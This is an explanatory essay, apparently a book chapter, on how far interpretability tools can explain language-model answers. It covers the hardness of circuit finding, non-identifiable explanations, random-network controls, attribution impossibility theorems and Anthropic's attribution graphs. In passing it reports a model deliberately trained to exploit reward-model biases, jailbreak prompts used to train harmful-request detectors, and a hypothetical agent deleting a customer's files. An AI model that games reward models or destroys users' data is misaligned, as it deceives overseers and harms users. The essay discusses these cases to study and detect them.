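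The proof turns a famous hard problem, finding groups of mutual friends at a party, into a question about circuits. For a party with 5 guests and 6 pairs of friends, we might ask whether any 3 guests are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each friendship and 2 more, or 13 in total. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of 8 neurons (3 guests, 3 friendships and the 2 extra neurons) only if such a trio exists. A method that quickly found small circuits in all networks could therefore also quickly find groups of mutual friends at parties of any size.

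Circuits are hard to find even when the search is limited to small ones. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 neurons from 1,000, and about 3 × 10^23 ways to choose 10. Adolfi and colleagues proved, assuming a second widely believed conjecture, that the problem stays intractable even when the circuit has few neurons and the weights are small.

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that even approximating the smallest circuit is computationally infeasible in general. If the smallest circuit has 50 neurons, a method guaranteed to come within 10% would return one with no more than 55. An ideal method would let researchers get as close to the smallest size as they liked by running it for longer.

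*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up, reports that many of the questions it covers are also intractable, but some less ambitious ones can be solved quickly. These include finding neurons that are active for every input in one set and inactive for every input in another, and finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it.

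A quasi-minimal circuit is a part of a network that reproduces its output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. To find one in a network of 1,024 neurons, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and delete the first 512. If the output stays the same, they delete half of the remainder, and if it changes, they restore half of what they deleted. The network works with no deletions and fails when every neuron is gone, so at some point in the order, deleting one more neuron breaks it. Halving the range each time locates that neuron in 10 tests, and the circuit consists of that neuron and all the ones after it. The circuit may still include hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing, so it is a much weaker explanation than the smallest circuit.

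### Why hard problems are sometimes easy

NP-hardness describes the worst case. It means that no method is fast on every network, including networks that someone has deliberately built to encode a hard puzzle. Training doesn't build networks to encode such puzzles, and the networks it produces may be far easier to search.

Even large instances of NP-hard problems can sometimes be solved. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved it was the shortest. Gao and colleagues likewise found circuits of about a dozen neurons in their sparse transformers without testing every combination.

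This reply is only a hope until someone shows which property of trained networks makes the search easy. Ordinary language models are also much denser than Gao's, and most of the tools researchers use on them come without guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that most current algorithms for finding circuits are heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but may fall short of the best circuit by an unknown amount.

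An answer may still have an explanation despite the hardness results, and that explanation does not have to be the smallest one possible. But the results undermine a common argument for optimism. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that people can fully reverse-engineer networks because researchers can observe everything inside them and run any experiment they like, though this takes as much effort as interpreting biological networks. Adolfi and colleagues respond that some questions about a system are computationally hard to answer even with complete access to it.

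### Many circuits for one answer

A common shortcut is to remove parts of the network one at a time, restoring any part whose removal changes the behaviour. ACDC, a well-known tool for finding circuits, prunes connections this way. The result can depend on the order of removal. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, the researcher will remove whichever one they test first and then have to keep the other.

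In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated how often a network has more than one acceptable explanation. They trained networks on simple logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation, so their results don't depend on the flaws of any search method.

They first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour, then asked what each part of the circuit was computing. In one network trained on XOR, a function with only four possible inputs, they found 85 circuits that gave the right output every time. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

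A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron with inputs A and B has an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. A researcher who treats any activation above 0.3 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while one who uses a threshold of 0.8 will conclude that it computes "A and B". Both gates can appear in a correct way of computing XOR, so examining later parts of the circuit may not settle which interpretation is right.

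Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that matched them. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Many incompatible circuits remained even when they chose only the smallest ones.

There are signs that explanations of larger models are not unique either. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model depending on how they do the analysis, and this is perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a popular method called EAP-IG finds markedly different circuits when researchers merely paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour, so it is unclear whether a circuit captures the behaviour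 or only quirks of the chosen prompts.

Several explanations can be correct without contradicting each other, as in Clara's case, where there was one at each of Marr's three levels. Two circuits might also be versions of the same underlying procedure, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests. It is a problem when two explanations agree on every test so far but predict different results for the next one. If one circuit implies that Clara's postcode is irrelevant and another implies that it can lead to a refusal, the bank can't treat them as equally good.

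### An experiment that tells the circuits apart

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which the right experiment leaves only one explanation. A network receives an input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

To test the circuit that consists only of A, a researcher sets B to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. It does, because A alone carries the signal. The circuit that consists only of B passes for the same reason. A researcher who prefers smaller circuits can rule out the circuit with both neurons but still can't choose between A and B, since the two are interchangeable.

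The researcher can do more than switch neurons off. Suppose X is 0 and the researcher forces one neuron to be 1, which makes the full network output 1. The three circuits predict the following results:

| Circuit | Normal behaviour | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| B only | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

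Only the circuit with both neurons makes the right prediction every time. The apparent tie came from running too few experiments, and it disappeared when more were run.

The general problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence does not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources. The first is overdetermination, as in the example, where the network really has two independent pathways, each sufficient to produce the output. Researchers can reduce it with more varied experiments. The second is underspecification, where the method allows so many kinds of explanation that several fit the data by luck. The remedy is to allow fewer or simpler explanations.

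Adding an experiment can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. Researchers can make progress this way because, unlike historians, they can rerun a network as often as they like with any neuron set to any value. In the example, it was obvious which neurons to change. But in a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody yet has a general method for choosing the experiments that would expose it. A high score on tests that swap activations between inputs does not prove that an explanation is unique, because incompatible explanations can score just as well.

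Because of non-identifiability, reproducing the output is not enough to show that a circuit is the only correct explanation. Further testing could still settle whether it is.

### What a dead salmon can teach

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs' content. A scan contains thousands of spots, and if each has a 5% chance of seeming relevant by accident, 10,000 of them will produce about 500 false discoveries. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for false discoveries.

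Interpretability has its own dead salmons. The equivalent experiment is to apply a method to a network whose weights are random, so that it has learned nothing, and see whether the method still returns an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects many cases where this happened:

- Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some maps of the pixels that mattered to an image-recognition network still looked plausible after they had randomized its weights.
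- Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers that nobody had trained.
- Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations for random networks as well as trained ones.
- Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching a network to a high-level algorithm can, in general, produce a match for a random network.

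Some of these results are less surprising than they sound, because a random network still passes on information about its input. Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from the network's activations. If a film review contains the word "awful", a random network will turn that word into a consistent pattern of numbers, and the probe can learn that this pattern goes with negative reviews. The probe's success then reflects the review and the probe more than anything the network does.

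### Comparing with random networks

The obvious safeguard is to run the same analysis on random networks and see whether the trained one does better. If a researcher tests B random networks, the formula for the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A low p-value means that a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The lowest possible value is about 0.01 with 100 random networks, and just below the usual threshold of 0.05 with 20.

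*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe. One kind was meant to read from BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. The test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions at any layer, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. Yet the probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which many researchers would have reported as evidence that BERT represents sentiment.

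When the probes were instead used to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after those vectors pass through random layers.

The last experiment looked for a map of the world in Pythia-160m, a small language model. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations as it read their names. The vectors for the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before the first layer. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly, which left the trained model clearly ahead. Training therefore had a real effect, but a much smaller one than a comparison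 with guessing would suggest.

These tests weaken some claims about what networks represent and support others. So false discoveries in random networks are a reason to use better controls, not evidence that trained networks have nothing to discover. The controls also take fairly little compute, since most need no retraining and some need only one extra run of the model.

### Explanations as estimates

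A comparison with random networks can't tell a researcher which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The researcher must first specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its mistakes. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error,

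L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the model's answer to q, e's prediction for q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For Clara's bank, the questions could include what the model would recommend if she had lower debts or a different postcode, and D could be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. An explanation that got 5 out of 100 such questions wrong would have an average error of 0.05.

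The explanation with the lowest error is the best one for that purpose. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. If even the best one has a high error, explanations of that form do not suit the network.

This proposal accepts that a network has no single correct explanation independent of purpose. Some researchers hold that a network implements one algorithm and that their job is to find it. The paper replies that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they face the same problem. Others, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi, would choose between explanations by their simplicity and other virtues. That often helps, but it can't decide between two equally simple circuits, such as A and B in the example.

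A researcher using the framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, though the framework would make that choice visible. It is not meant for exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test, or for studies of whether people understand an explanation.

Work in 2026 has begun to provide stronger guarantees. *Certified Circuits* aims to certify that a method would still find the same circuit if the set of examples changed within certain limits. It also describes work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies that a given circuit remains faithful when the input changes slightly. A stable circuit is not necessarily the only one, since a method could consistently find one circuit and miss another. But stability rules out explanations that depend on the accidental wording of a few prompts.

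### Ranking the inputs

Many people try to explain a model without looking inside it. They use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by importance. ("Feature" here means an entry in the input, such as Clara's debts, not something the network represents internally.) *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular group of these methods can fail to do better than guessing on questions people use them to answer.

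The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output for a baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each part of the input, the method scores each part on its own. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

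Completeness can produce misleading scores. In the loan example, either Clara's new job or her postcode was enough to add 2.0 to the lead of "Refuse". SHAP would divide this equally and give each of them 1.0, so Clara might think that moving house would lower the lead by 1.0. Moving would not change the lead, because her new job would still add the full 2.0.

The theorem shows that the problem is much more general. Suppose two banks have models that look only at monthly debt payments, and the baseline is an applicant who pays €300:

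| Monthly debt payments | Bank 1: chance of refusal | Bank 2: chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| €300 (baseline) | 20% | 20% |
| €800 | 50% | 70% |
| €900 (Clara) | 60% | 60% |
| €1,000 | 70% | 50% |

Any complete method must give Clara's debts a score of 40 percentage points at both banks, because that is the difference between her result and the baseline. She therefore can't tell from the score which bank she is dealing with, even though reducing her payments to €800 would help her at the first and hurt her at the second.

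Bilodeau and colleagues proved that someone can construct such a pair for any two kinds of local behaviour and any score. They express the consequence in terms of two error rates. Suppose an analyst uses the scores to decide whether an input affects the output. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly saying that it does, and specificity is the chance of correctly saying that it doesn't, each measured on the model where the analyst does worst. The theorem says that

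specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 50% on each, which also adds up to 1, so the analyst can't guarantee doing better than a coin.

The result depends on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the question is about, as €300 is outside €800 to €1,000. The set of possible models must also include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly for linear models. The proof also treats inputs as continuous quantities, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to inputs with enough separate values.

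Like the hardness of finding circuits, this is a worst-case result and might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks on eight datasets, training 10 networks for each. They checked whether explanation methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Some simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, did better on simple tables of data. On images, all the methods were about as good as guessing.

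The theorem limits only one family of methods, not explanation in general, as Suzuki and Wang also point out. Even within feature attribution, the gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently tiny changes, because it measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with different inputs. Clara's bank could enter €800 and look at the result. This is more reliable than an importance score, but like any counterfactual, it doesn't show the steps that led to the refusal.

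## How far current tools can trace a single answer

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for recovering some of the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active while a model processed one prompt, with arrows from each feature to the ones it influenced. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

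The graphs convincingly explained some answers but helped little with most of the prompts the researchers tried. The failures have several causes, and better tools have already reduced some of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

The method grew out of the sparse autoencoder. This network takes a list of a model's activations, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations that are mostly zero, and uses the long list to rebuild the original one. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize

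reconstruction error + λ × (number of active features)

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Some versions penalize the total strength of the features instead of their number. Another version, TopK, has no penalty but lets only a fixed number of features be active at once.

Suppose a model has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains three features. Feature A adds 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second for each unit of its own activation. Feature B adds 1 to the first neuron only, and feature C adds 1 to the second only. If λ is 2, the autoencoder's options include these:

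| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Reconstruction error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 5 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B at 3 and C at 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C at 4 | 0 and 4 | 9 | 11 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 25 | 25 |

Using A alone gives the lowest loss, so training favours a dictionary that contains A if the model often produces activations in this proportion. If λ were 30, the loss would be lower with every feature off, despite the error. A high penalty for each feature therefore gives short descriptions that miss more of what the model is doing.

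Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They label the features afterwards, mainly by reading text that activates them, and they have no list of the model's true features to check the dictionary against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that current dictionaries come close to such a list, and are unsure whether one exists.

The penalty on active features can also produce odd concepts. A dictionary may have a feature for US cities that stays off for New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover those two. Researchers call this feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

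Changes in training can reduce some of these defects. For example, the formula above depends only on how often features are active on average, so two features that are each active on 10% of tokens incur the same total penalty as a pair active on 19% and 1%. Training therefore does not discourage features that are active very often, which frequently have no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 for the even pair and about 0.036 for the uneven pair, so the uneven pair now incurs a larger penalty. This change largely eliminated the overactive features and made reconstruction only slightly worse. They also report that a newer design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, substantially reduces absorption.

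### Building a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but explaining an answer also requires showing how one set of features leads to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a related network called a transcoder. It takes in the information entering a layer and uses only a few active features to predict what the layer's feed-forward part will add to it. In their "cross-layer" version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

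They then replaced all the model's feed-forward neurons with these features. The resulting replacement model does roughly the same job as the original, but its parts are easier to read. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and the largest for a small experimental model with 18 layers had 10 million.

The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. Wherever its prediction differs from what the original model computes, they add the difference as an "error node", which affects later steps but is itself unexplained. They also copy the original model's attention weights and hold them fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

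With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the Texas feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The second feature becomes active if the sum of all such contributions passes a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so software removes the least important parts. It first converts the arrows into shares, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence of each node on every other is

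B = A + A² + A³ + …

A gives the influence along direct arrows, A² gives the influence along paths of two arrows, and so on. Suppose "Austin" gets 50% of its input from Texas features, 30% from features for naming a capital and 20% directly from Dallas features. The Texas features get 80% of their input from the Dallas features and 20% from an error node. The influence of the Dallas features on "Austin" is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, and the influence of the error node is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

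Ameisen and colleagues can usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. For one prompt about an acronym, they measured how much of the input to the important nodes each smaller graph still accounted for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This measurement on a real model shows the same conflict between completeness and brevity as Clara's case. A graph of just 27 nodes leaves out much of what drove the answer.

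In the last step before testing, researchers manually label the remaining features and group those that do the same job for this prompt. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers treated them as one.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the ending from a similar sentence in training.

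In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the name of a capital. The Texas features and this group together activated features that promote "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" operated alongside this two-step route.

All this describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the explanation by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital.

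In the most convincing test, the researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

A memorized sentence about Dallas would not account for this result. The model must have a step that takes in a state and helps produce its capital, and the researchers had found the features that carry the state's identity into that step. The explanation is also contrastive, as Lipton asked. The Texas features explain why the model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the features for naming a capital explain why it wrote "Austin" rather than another place in Texas.

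The test is limited because researchers often have to push features well outside their normal range to change the answer. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes took a larger push. The test also holds part of the model fixed, so some effects on other features will match the graph whatever the model would normally do. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

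### Several causes at once

Researchers found several routes to the answer for nearly every prompt they examined. In one experiment, they studied a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to please reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. The model had learned about a set of invented biases in these programs, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate".

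The graph showed only a weak route to this answer from the features for the reward models' biases. Stronger routes came from ordinary cooking features, including ones for herbs, which had acquired a direct connection to "chocolate". Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A cause can make a small contribution and still decide the outcome, as a single vote can in a close election. Someone who reported only the strongest route would have missed the bias features' effect on the answer.

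The graphs have also revealed steps that the answer doesn't show. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. They found such plans in about half the poems they investigated. For the others, they can't tell whether the model had no plan or the dictionary lacked the relevant features.

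### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal and based on prompts they chose themselves, so it doesn't show what share of all answers the method can explain. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

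Another widely quoted figure, that the replacement model matches the original about half the time, comes from the small 18-layer model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without corrections and checked whether its most probable next token matched the original's. They used only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude very easy predictions. The largest replacement model matched the original in 50% of these cases.

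This test is demanding because a mistake in one layer can spread through all the later ones. For the same reason, it shows how far the readable features are from reproducing the model's full computation. By a standard measure of error, they failed to reproduce about 11.5% of the feed-forward activity in the small model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error was higher in Haiku even though an average of 235 features were active per token, compared with 88 in the small model.

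The corrections guarantee that the graph produces the right answer, but not that its steps match the model's own. To check this, the researchers suppressed individual features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the effects the graphs implied. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions were fairly good for the next layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

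The cross-layer design is one source of error. For a prompt about Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version combined the repeated features and did not show this reinforcement. Its graph was shorter and easier to read, but it is less faithful if the original model also reinforces these features across layers.

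The design is nevertheless an improvement overall. On one prompt, 61% of the influence could be traced from input to output through features alone with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with the older kind. Enlarging the dictionary also helps, though each increase helps less than the last.

### Answers that depend on attention

The graphs show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it, because the method copies the attention weights and holds them fixed. In some cases, this leaves out the most important part of the explanation.

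If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again, a language model will predict "Sally" next. Researchers have known for years that an attention head does this by attending to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copying it. The attribution graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

In a more serious example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to answer a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature was active on the tokens after option B. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option. Changing these features affected the answer, but the researchers were still unsure how the attention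 heads used them.

This is a shortcoming of the method, not a sign that attention can't be explained. How much one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each position. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers published an extension that breaks attention down into contributions from these pairs. In the "Aunt Sally" example, it can connect a feature for "Aunt" at the current position with a feature at the earlier "Sally" that indicates it followed "Aunt".

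The extension fills in some of the missing steps, but it gives people more to read. If 235 features are active at each of two positions, one attention head has 235 × 235, or 55,225, pairs to consider. Most contribute very little, so software can remove many of them, but each removal makes the explanation less complete.

### Features that were silent

The graphs also normally show only active features, so they can miss cases where an answer depends on a feature that another feature switched off.

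Tracing can suggest why a model invents an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer seem to be active by default when someone asks a question. When the question is about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for that person suppress these default features and the model answers. They stay active for the made-up name "Michael Batkin", so the model declines. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the model probably invented a paper by a real researcher because the name was familiar enough to suppress these features.

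Explaining such an answer requires asking why the features for declining to answer were inactive, but those features won't appear in the graph unless the researcher already suspects them. Only a few hundred of the 30 million features are active per token, so nearly all the others are inactive too. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features that were active for only one of the two. This works when there is an obvious comparison. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for features that would become active if one other feature were removed, but they had not yet developed it.

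### Dark matter

The error nodes are a deeper worry than the missing attention. An error node shows that something in the model affected the answer but not what it was, much as astronomers infer dark matter from its gravitational effect on stars they can see. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, included his worry about unobservable dark matter in models among the main hurdles the field still faced in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

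Rare features are hard to find because the autoencoder is trained to reduce its average error. If a concept appears once in every billion tokens, learning a feature for it would reduce that error by almost nothing, so the space in the dictionary will normally go to something more common. A larger dictionary has more room, but it needs far more text and computing power to learn from examples this rare.

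In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model.

How well a single answer can be traced depends on how much of this hidden material took part in it. In the Dallas example, error nodes were present, but the explanation still predicted the result of the swap. In another example, a user wrote a request for malicious software in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features for refusing but couldn't trace what had activated them.

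People are particularly likely to want an explanation when a model receives unusual input, which is where a dictionary trained on ordinary text does worst. Training on more varied text should help with known kinds of unusual input, but it can't guarantee that the dictionary will cover new kinds.

Recent work offers another way around the problem: studying the model's own neurons instead of translating the model into a separate dictionary. Cammarata's neuron audit and the 2026 technical paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues both do this. Neurons are part of the original computation, so using them as the units of explanation introduces no reconstruction error. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that graphs made of strongly active neurons were substantially worse than transcoders. Tigges and colleagues had more encouraging results with a newer model, whose predictions depended mainly on its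 strongest neuron activations.

This approach may still leave dark matter in the weaker activations, which are fully visible but which nobody has explained. Some of them may matter in rare cases. The neuron results weaken Olah's worry if it is about features that no instrument can detect, but they do less to answer the worry that there is too much for anyone to interpret.

### A simpler tool on a practical task

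If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should be useful in practice. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful user requests to Google's Gemma 2 model. They compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which scores each request by a weighted sum of the model's activations.

Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless ones contained alarming words but asked only for something like a word count. The main test used 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. They had expected the autoencoder to do better than the probe on this test, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns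 in the training data.

The linear probe instead did better than the autoencoder's features on the new requests. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.999 on the new requests. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, but they were still noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

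Another test showed that the autoencoder was losing information. The researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Its score fell by about 0.002 on requests similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on the new requests, or 0.039 after the further training. An explanation built from these features could therefore leave out information that the model was able to use.

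The features did help in one respect, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers fixed this before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could also expose such faults. Autoencoders seldom had an advantage on the many datasets they tested.

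Google DeepMind's team responded by giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour. Smith and colleagues say the cause of the poor result is unclear. The dictionary may be missing the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may depend on too many concepts for a few features to capture.

The linear probe shows that the model's activations contain enough information to recognize a harmful request, but not what the model does with that information or whether it affects the answer. A bank could train a very accurate probe to predict when its model will refuse a loan, and still not be able to tell Clara why it refused hers. The result is evidence that current dictionaries are flawed, but the probe, which uses no dictionary, doesn't offer a better explanation.

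### One token out of thousands

An attribution graph explains one token, which is enough for "Austin" and would be enough for the word "Refuse" in Clara's case. But many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and agents (models that use software tools to complete a task) may write far more.

The full graph grows quickly with the length of the text. With 235 active features per token, a prompt of 10 tokens has 2,350 active features and about 2.8 million possible pairs. A record of 10,000 tokens would have 2.35 million active features and nearly 3 trillion pairs. When Anthropic's researchers published the method, they had used it only on prompts of up to about 100 tokens.

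Pruning makes tracing long texts more manageable. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in many of their graphs, the model collected information from earlier tokens in its first few layers and did most of the remaining computation at the final token. If this is also true of long texts, most of the record of the computation will be irrelevant to any one token.

But someone still has to choose which tokens to explain. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. The graph for the word "delete" might lead back to a sentence the agent wrote 3,000 tokens earlier, saying that the files were duplicates. To find out why the agent wrote that sentence, an investigator would need another graph for one of its tokens, which might lead to an even earlier sentence. In some cases, the agent won't have settled on its decision at any single token.

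The work is also slow. A trained researcher can spot the main mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting further tests. At that rate, explaining every token in a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six months to a year of full-time work. Few people would need every token explained, since they rarely need to know why a model produced a comma.

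This is the shortfall that better tools seem most likely to reduce. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that lets anyone make attribution graphs for several models with public weights. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a way to automate part of the annotation, which had taken several days by hand for the Dallas graph. The method runs related prompts through the model and groups features by how they respond. AI agents can also write and test the labels, as they did for neurons in the 2026 work by Tigges and colleagues.

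Automation can reduce the work of tracing an answer without making the explanation shorter. If software traced all 1,000 tokens overnight, a person would still have to read the result or rely on a summary, which would itself have to be tested for faithfulness.

### Finding problems without explaining every answer

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with other flaws. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready. In June 2026, the researchers Horvitz and West similarly warned that understanding of AI lags behind its capability.

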